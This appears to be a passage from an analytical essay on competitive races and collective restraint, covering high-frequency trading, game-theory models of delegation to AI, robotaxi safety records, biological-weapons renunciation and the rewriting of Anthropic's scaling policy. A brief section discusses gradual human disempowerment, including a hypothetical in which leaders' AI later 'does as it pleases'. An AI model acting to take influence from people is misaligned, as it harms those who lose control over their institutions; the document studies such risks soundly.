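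*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) notes that electronic markets have on the whole made trading cheaper, with most of the improvement coming before the late 2000s. Defenders of high-frequency trading credit it with making markets more efficient, while critics worry about instability and about investors who cannot afford the fastest equipment (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Both sides can be right, because replacing a human trader with a computer is a different step from replacing a fast computer with a slightly faster one.

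The second step became a race because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00, and a sudden rise in the price of US stock futures in Chicago makes the share worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms that have seen the same rise send messages to buy at the old price. If one of those messages arrives before the cancellation, its sender buys the share for a penny less than it is worth. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

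The firms in this race all have the same information, so they can win only by being faster. They have therefore paid for microwave links, undersea cables, space next to the exchanges' computers, and chips with the trading rules built in. Around 2010 they commonly measured the race in thousandths of a second, and by 2021 in millionths or even billionths. No human can react that quickly, so a firm that wants to compete has to let a machine decide whether to buy, sell or cancel. People can only set the rules in advance and check the results later.

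Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who proposed this account, tested it on two investments: futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares and a fund that tracks the same index. When their prices briefly diverge, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. As machines got faster, these opportunities lasted for less and less time, so firms had to act more quickly to win the money. The profit from each opportunity stayed about the same, although competition would usually be expected to reduce it. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

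### What the races cost

Measuring the whole market was harder because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, such as when a firm tries to buy at an old price but arrives too late. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK-listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues could search these roughly 2.2 billion messages for moments when several traders tried to trade the same share at the same price and only some succeeded.

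They found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest companies listed in London. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. Each race was worth about £2 on average, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them, judged by prices one second later.

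These small amounts add up. Firms that offer to buy or sell shares know that faster traders will sometimes snipe them, so they set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits equal roughly £53 for every million pounds traded outside the races. Investors' trading costs are so low that eliminating the races would still reduce them by about 17 percent. They put the total at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and, with less certainty, $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on what counts as a race.

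Firms compete for the $5 billion, but the data do not show how much of it they spend on speed. The six most active firms won 82 percent of the races. Slower firms stayed in the market and supplied 58 percent of the shares and bids that traders picked off in races, so a firm can survive without being among the fastest, but being slow costs it money.

### Why no trader could slow down

In a made-up example, six equally fast firms compete in races for prizes totalling 60 a year, and each spends 4 a year to stay fast. Each wins a sixth of the races and earns 10 − 4 = 6. If one firm stops paying for speed, it wins nothing and the other five earn 12 − 4 = 8 each. If all six stop, each still wins a sixth of the races and earns 10. But any one of them could then pay 4, win every race and earn 60 − 4 = 56. Each firm therefore earns more by paying for speed, whatever the others do, although all six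 would earn more if none paid.

A firm that slows down alone also does nothing for investors, because the other five still win the whole prize. An agreement among competitors can solve their own problem without helping the public much. If all six firms agreed to slow down, they would save 24 on equipment between them, but investors would still pay the 60. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that sniping is profitable even when everyone sees the news at the same moment and has identical equipment, because the exchange still has to put somebody's message first.

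### Changing the exchange instead

As a remedy, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the exchange's rules. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a very short interval and processes them together at one price. Arriving a few millionths of a second earlier within the interval no longer helps, so traders who want the same share have to compete by offering a better price. A firm with an outdated offer also has until the end of the interval to cancel it. Computers would still do the trading, but the reward for a tiny speed advantage would largely disappear.

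A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange imposes on messages. If it delayed all messages equally, including cancellations, the fastest trader's would still arrive first. An asymmetric speed bump delays attempts to trade against an existing offer but not cancellations, so the firm that made the offer has time to withdraw it. Aquilina and colleagues list speed-bump proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange. They found no broad agreement among regulators about which interventions, if any, were appropriate. Their 17 percent saving is an estimate of what a successful redesign would achieve, calculated from trading under the old rules.

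Exchanges had a financial reason to keep the old design. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, show that US stock exchanges earn on average only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They earn much more by selling speed, through faster data and space for traders' computers beside their own. Budish and colleagues estimate that these sales earned the three main US exchange groups $675 million to $790 million in 2015. If this income then grew by 10 percent a year, which they consider conservative, it reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. A design that made speed worthless would end most of it.

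Unlike any single trader, one exchange could have changed the market. In Budish and colleagues' model, traders can easily move between exchanges, so the first exchange to fix the problem would attract business and could charge for the improvement. But other exchanges could copy the fix. Competition would then push trading fees back down, and all the exchanges would have lost their income from speed. An exchange that foresees this will prefer to leave the problem unfixed, as long as its rivals do too.

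The exchanges are therefore in their own prisoner's dilemma, except that their restraint harms the public. Budish and colleagues show that exchanges can sustain this restraint when they interact repeatedly, and note that large established exchanges had not embraced the new design by 2024. Schelling's warning about conspirators applies here, because investors would benefit if the exchanges failed to cooperate.

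A regulator could require every exchange to change. Mary Jo White, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in 2014 that she was wary of rules prescribing an optimal trading speed but open to solutions that exchanges might adopt themselves, including frequent batch auctions. Budish and colleagues argue that a regulator could also make it worthwhile for one exchange to go first. It might protect that exchange from imitation for a limited time, or reduce the cost and risk of setting up a new one. They roughly estimate that the help needed would be very modest relative to the money at stake.

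### How far the trading case carries over

High-frequency trading shows that competition can push firms to give machines decisions that people are too slow to make, and that firms can keep competing on speed after further gains stop benefiting customers. The evidence for these speed races and their cost is strong because researchers could observe both winners and losers. The conclusion that no firm could profitably slow down is also well supported, but researchers inferred it by combining those data with a model and did not observe a firm trying to slow down.

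Most firms that delegate to AI are in a different position from traders. The first trader to act on an opportunity takes all the profit, while an insurer that processes claims a day later than its rival will keep most of its customers. Traders also learn within seconds whether a decision made money, whereas an insurer might need years to discover that its AI system rejects valid claims. Slow feedback could make a firm more cautious, or it could let managers copy a rival's mistake before anyone notices it. Military commanders may compete on reaction time more as traders do, but that is not evidence about ordinary businesses.

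The surveys indicate that many executives at these businesses feel pressure not to fall behind, and some say they spend money before they know what they are getting. It is plausible but unproven that this pressure causes much of the AI adoption we see, since real productivity gains, optimism and investors' demands could produce similar behaviour. The claim that firms would be better off if all held back still rests on theoretical models. So does the claim that competition is leading them to give up final decisions as well as routine work, because most of the data record whether a firm uses AI, not who makes the final decisions.

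## When can one actor's restraint work?

For most industries, nobody has established that competitive delegation is a collective action trap. Human oversight may save a firm more than it costs, in which case the firm would keep it even if every rival dropped it. Firms may also be willing to limit delegation as long as others do, and a manager who mistakes that situation for a trap will delegate needlessly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse AI companies as if they cared only about profit, but warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

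Delegation may also leave everyone better off. If AI systems become more accurate than insurers' staff, customers gain when all insurers adopt them. Game theorists call this kind of situation Deadlock, and the single rounds of the AI race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* are examples. Competition in such a game is a problem only if it harms outsiders.

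### Three games that look alike

The table compares the trap with two other games that rival firms might be playing. It gives one firm's payoff for each combination of choices, and its rival faces the same figures. The figures for the trap are the two insurers' profits.

| The firm | Its rival | Trap | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Delegates | Holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
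| Holds back | Delegates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delegates | Delegates | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The insurers would be in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, if customers punished a company for being the only one without human review but stopped paying attention once no company had it. Each insurer would then want to keep its reviewers as long as the other did. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes two hunters who can each be sure of a hare but need each other to catch a stag. Some writers think states racing to build superintelligence are in a similar position, because the winner would not get what it was racing for.

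One actor's restraint can work in a game of Chicken, named for two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will give way. Suppose two trading firms have automated systems that would crash the market if both used them at once. Each firm would like to be the only one to automate, but if its rival has already done so, it earns 2 by holding back and 1 by joining in. One firm's restraint prevents the crash, though its rival gets most of the benefit. The danger is that each firm tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

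News about a rival has a different effect in each game. Suppose a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trap, its expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* if it holds back and 2 + 2*p* if it delegates. Delegating is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so reassurance about the rival won't change the firm's choice. Only a change in the payoffs will help, such as a fine on both firms.

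If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a firm in the assurance game can expect 1 + 3*p* from holding back and 2 + *p* from delegating. Holding back is better once *p* is above one half, so credible information that the rival plans to hold back can be enough to make the firm do the same. In chicken, the expected payoffs are 2 + *p* from holding back and 1 + 3*p* from delegating, so holding back is better only if *p* is below one half. Reassurance would backfire there, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back will delegate. A rule about which firm holds back would help more.

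A firm in an assurance game also needs less confidence that its rival will hold back if it would lose less by holding back alone. If holding back alone earned 1.75 instead of 1, a 20 percent chance that the rival would do the same would be enough to justify restraint. Askell and colleagues list this low exposure as one of five factors that help companies cooperate. The others are trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little advantage from exploiting another's restraint, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

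### Questions that tell the games apart

Which game the actor is in depends on whether it would hold back if all the others did and whether it would hold back if none of them did.

| If all others held back | If no others did | Situation | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Holding back pays regardless | At most, better information about its own interests |
| Yes | No | Assurance game | Credible information about the others |
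| No | Yes | Chicken | A rule about who gives way, or a penalty |
| No | No | Trap, if all would gain from joint restraint | A change in the payoffs |

It is hard to find out whether a company would hold back if its rivals did, because an executive who says it would may only be shifting the blame to them. Researchers often match AI problems to games based on descriptions of the problems instead of asking the actors. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. These are reasonable first guesses, but the same rivalry can fit more than one game. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition between states both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt.

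With more than two actors, the number that must hold back before restraint pays also matters. Suppose each of ten firms earns 45 if it delegates. If it holds back, it earns 10 for each other firm that also holds back. When five firms hold back, each earns 40 and would do better to delegate. When six hold back, each earns 50, and the remaining four can earn 60 by joining them. An organiser who recruits six firms can therefore expect the rest to follow.

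A trap has no such tipping point. In the seven-firm layoff model, a firm loses 45 by holding back and gains 15 from each other firm that does so. Five firms that hold back together each come out 15 ahead, so Schelling's *k* is 5. But such a group may still need something to keep its members from leaving, because any one of them could earn 45 more by leaving while the others stayed. The two firms outside the group have no reason to join.

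How much a firm loses by waiting depends on whether it can catch up later. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of entering a market late, including learning from the leader's research and seeing what regulators will allow. If these outweigh the benefits of being first, a firm can hold back for a year, see what its rivals do and change course without losing much. A high-frequency trader cannot do this, but an insurer probably can, unless early adopters have by then gained data or customers that it can no longer get.

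### When careful firms win

An actor can maintain oversight of its AI without others' cooperation if the oversight pays for itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in control of most AI systems, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is driverless cars. When they wrote, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry. Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively, was about to shut down. Uber had sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for neglecting safety. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

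By late 2026, Waymo was still ahead. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the same figures, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not describe today's cars. The figures also compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show how much safer it is than Tesla.

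Tesla's approach has not clearly hurt it. In July 2026, Tesla said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In one week in October, they drove 438,000 miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the race "was never a real contest". But nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week, about seven times what Tesla drove in its best week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its Cybercab service. Without the miles driven and the causes, we can't tell from that number whether the cars are less safe than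 Waymo's.

Regulators played a large part in the careful firm's success. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, yet they also think Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Regulators now constrain Waymo too. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after three of them had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Sataua reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well. Waymo can withstand such a pause because it gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but it paused only when a regulator prompted it to.

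Waymo also delegated the driving to AI, as its competitors hoped to do, and kept remote staff to help when a car gets into difficulty. Its success suggests that a company that delegates carefully can beat one that delegates carelessly, but not that a taxi company could survive by keeping its human drivers.

The argument works best when people can trace harm to the firm that caused it, which is relatively easy after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrast, because researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do, and TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely on such systems more. A gradual loss of human influence over companies and governments would be even harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that careful firms will always win without help. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they credit regulation with ending races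 to the bottom in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats.

Better AI could also make oversight unprofitable for a firm while the public still benefits from it. Suppose an insurer's AI system gets 2 percent of claims wrong. Each mistake costs the company 400 in appeals and lost business and costs the customer another 1,000. A human check costs 5 per claim and catches three-quarters of the mistakes. It saves the company 6 per claim, so it is worth paying for whatever rivals do. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the check saves the company only 3 per claim, and the company will drop it. But the check would still save the company and its customers a combined 10.50 per claim, more than it costs.

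Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give regulators time to respond. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and predicts that advanced AI will spread much faster. If AI does spread that fast, firms may drop their checks before anyone has learned which ones mattered.

### Would powerful people compete away their own power?

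Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls "very rough". He accepts that AI could take influence away from most people, but doubts that it would take influence from those at the top. A few governments and companies would control the most powerful systems. If those systems were aligned, meaning roughly that they did what their owners wanted, they could warn their owners when the owners were about to lose control. Davidson asks why the owners would then keep competing.

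He thinks they would probably face the same few rivals repeatedly, which can make restraint stable. Suppose each of the two insurers keeps its reviewers until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A company that breaks this arrangement earns 4 instead of 3 in the first year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. It does better to keep its reviewers if it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. But each company has to notice quickly if the other drops its reviewers, and neither can set up the arrangement alone.

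Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because an aligned system might serve people better than they could serve themselves. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual process would leave more time to respond than a sudden one.

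One reply on the same page, from someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that leaders may accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Those who accept gain resources immediately, so others have to accept similar terms to keep up. Leaders who refuse may lose their positions to those who accept, even if they foresee the outcome. The reply adds that rivals who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

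Another reply is that the people at the top do not control their institutions. The British state still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how it spends them. A commenter answers that kings lost much of their power through revolutions and the threat of them. Davidson's own objection to the bargain is that it assumes misaligned AI. An owner with an aligned system could let it compete as hard as any other and still keep the proceeds.

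The more caution slows growth, the faster selection would remove cautious actors. Suppose cautious firms start with half of an industry and grow by 5 percent a year while the rest grow by 8 percent. After 25 years, the cautious firms still have about a third of the industry. If the rest grow by 35 percent a year instead, the cautious firms have less than 8 percent after ten years. Neither side has estimated the actual difference in growth rates. It may be small if cautious owners insist only on keeping ownership and a right to intervene, but it could become very large as AI gets faster if they insist on understanding every decision.

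Davidson also makes the best case he can for the view he is criticising. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states, leaders who persuade themselves that nothing is wrong, and AI systems that cannot verify each other's promises. He found this case more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks power will be more concentrated than this, making coordination easier. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a few well-informed leaders would all ruin themselves. It offers little reassurance to an insurer with a hundred competitors, or to people outside the leading group, since leaders can protect their own power without protecting anyone else's.

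### A lead large enough to spend

A firm that is far ahead can slow down and remain first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when a leader would want to slow down, though its model is about the speed of AI development rather than delegation.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of progress it makes and shrinks at a rate β for each unit its rival makes.

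In the simplest version, the disaster occurs with constant probability λ per unit of time while the leader is ahead of safety research. A leader that has just caught up with safety research can slow to its pace or race ahead. If it slows down alone, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the risk λ. If both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress partly offsets the loss from its own.

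With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these amounts are 1 and 0.5. If λ is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, both firms may race or both may slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do, much as in an assurance game. If λ is below 0.5, both firms prefer a race, though the public might not.

The leader's restraint works because the risk depends on the most advanced firm, so a firm in second place does not reduce the risk by slowing down. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide their progress for a time, a firm could build a lead before its rival responded. At middling levels of risk, a long enough delay made joint restraint impossible. The result also depends on a disaster that would destroy the firms' own profits. A leader that expects to prosper while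 the public loses influence lacks this reason to slow down.

### A market that sellers cannot ignore

One actor can also change an industry if it sets the terms on which competitors sell. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. Carmakers did not want to give up such a large market, and because the rule applied to all of them, none lost Californian customers to a rival selling dirtier cars. The federal government then set limits modelled on California's for 1968 cars.

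A dominant buyer can do the same without passing a law. Suppose a government department bought insurance only from companies that kept human review, and its business was worth 2 to each of the two insurers. If its rival kept human review, an insurer would earn 5 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If its rival dropped it, the insurer would earn 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Keeping human review would therefore be the dominant strategy. But the insurers might review only the department's claims and automate everyone else's. They could also turn away a small buyer that made the same demand. The buyer also has to accept higher prices, which is easier for a government department than for a firm with competitors.

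### The renunciation of biological weapons

Restraint can also set an example that leads to a wider agreement, as Anthropic hoped its safety policy would among AI developers. The best-known precedent comes from arms control. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as immunisation, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The US military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

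The country gave up little by this decision. Officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, because their effects were slow and hard to control, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also potentially cheap enough for much poorer states, so by developing them further the United States risked spreading a technology that would erode its own advantage. So it had good reason to hold back whether or not others did.

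The announcement also helped produce a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons a few months earlier, and Nixon endorsed the proposal's aims. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nixon's decision made American support more credible, but it is hard to know how much difference his example made, because Britain's proposal came first.

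The convention prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

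Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was hiding its own programme until he visited former American facilities in 1991. If other Soviet officials believed the same, the American example failed partly because they could not check it. But proof of American restraint would not have changed their minds if they simply wanted an advantage. The United States could tolerate being wrong about its rival because it had given up weapons it did not think it needed. A firm that loses customers every month it holds back is much less able to tolerate such a mistake.

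## What happened to AI developers' promises to hold back alone?

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful AI if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, giving competition as the reason. This is the best-documented test of one competitor's promise to hold back, because Anthropic has published every version of the policy. The policy covers developing and releasing AI more than delegating to it, so it is only indirect evidence about insurers and other firms that use AI. But a developer that is the only one to pause has the same difficulty as an insurer that is the only one to keep its reviewers.

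### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on US biosafety standards for handling dangerous organisms. More dangerous abilities required stronger safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training one, Anthropic needed security that would make the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing one, Anthropic had to have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

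Anthropic promised to test for the next level at least every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a test showed warning signs and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not relax its standards just because other companies' models were already dangerous, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency" in which AI could help in the defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

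### A wider escape clause

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the commitment to pause but widened the exception, again in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

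Anthropic justified this by arguing that its own models would add little to the risk in such a case. That may well be true, but every developer could use the same argument. Suppose an attacker needs only one model without safeguards, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if all developers keep their safeguards, 10 percent if one drops them, and 11 percent if two do. Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, a second adds only one percentage point by doing the same. If either then restores its safeguards, the risk falls only from 11 to 10 percent. Both can correctly say that their own restraint would change little, although together they could reduce the risk to 1 percent.

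The words "or was about to" could also lead two developers with this clause to lower their safeguards before either had done anything dangerous, if each expected the other to go ahead without safeguards.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced most of this. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise before the promise had required it to pause.

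The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, its own plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and tests of how its models behave. It recommends a much stronger standard for the industry, which is that every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

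In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that some of these recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. They add that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and promised to maintain its level 3 protections whatever others did. The main change is to the starting point for future safeguards. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and must strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the rule no longer favours caution when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

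### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation for Anthropic. Two concern "highly capable" models. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

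| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
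| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The obligation to wait when ahead would rarely apply in a close race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that none would soon catch up. The obligation also ends if Anthropic loses its lead, which a long enough pause would cause.

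A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its obligation to match careful ones. This kind of conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if others verifiably do the same, can help preserve existing restraint but would not create any. If every developer adopted the same wording while none had strong safeguards, none would have to act. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply.

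The obligation to copy a better safeguard seems the most likely to take effect, because it requires only one good example and applies to models of any capability, but it is also the least demanding. The appendix does not require a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

Later revisions have left all three obligations unchanged. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and it has since written that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, request external reviews. In July it specified that a model counts as highly capable only if it speeds up AI progress overall. If AI made research much faster but other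 obstacles slowed progress by as much, the threshold would not be crossed.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its stock market debut in November. The article does not show that any of the three obligations had taken effect.

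### Honesty or a broken promise?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow.

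The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a danger threshold, because declaring that one had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The policy had come to depend heavily on a judgement in which Anthropic had a large stake, although this episode does not show that the incentive distorted that judgement.

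The rewrite reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If Anthropic finds that a model is highly capable, it may still have to delay, and it may need an external review if the public risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

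Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Many had understood the commitment to pause as binding despite the escape clause, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. The escape clause is also a weak defence because Anthropic did not claim that the conditions for using it had arisen, but instead changed the policy, as its board had always had the power to do. A competitor deciding whether to trust such a promise would have to ask what stops the company from rewriting it when it becomes burdensome.

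Williams and Freund also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, because Anthropic would have given something up. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would attract less attention. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely, but a company with Anthropic's influence can affect how likely it is. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly answered this by outlining a law that would include independent audits and limits on the pace of AI development.

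The old promise had some good effects. Anthropic says the policy forced it to prioritise safety work, and the company developed its level 3 protections under that policy. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which Williams and Freund say provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These effects came from safeguards a company could adopt while still competing, and from an example others could follow with little sacrifice. There is no comparable evidence that the promise could have made Anthropic accept a long pause while its competitors continued. We also don't know whether a pause would have had the consequences Anthropic feared, and the company had a strong financial interest in believing it would.

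### The exceptions in rivals' frameworks

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But its two best-known competitors had already given themselves the option to do so. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

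The requirement to remain more protective than a competitor slows a race to the bottom but may not prevent one. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 10, and two developers are at 10 when a third releases a similar model with safeguards at 2. The first two could both drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third. Their only remaining constraint would be their own judgement of how much this increased the overall risk, and each might think its contribution small.

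In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, saying they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later. Google DeepMind's wording leaves more room for judgement than OpenAI's clause, which is more specific about what a rival must do before OpenAI may relax its own safeguards.

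By early 2026, all three companies had written down that their strongest safeguards could depend on what their rivals did. These clauses do not prove that the companies are in a trap, because companies in an assurance game would write similar ones, and so would a company that simply wanted an excuse.

### Reports in place of a pause

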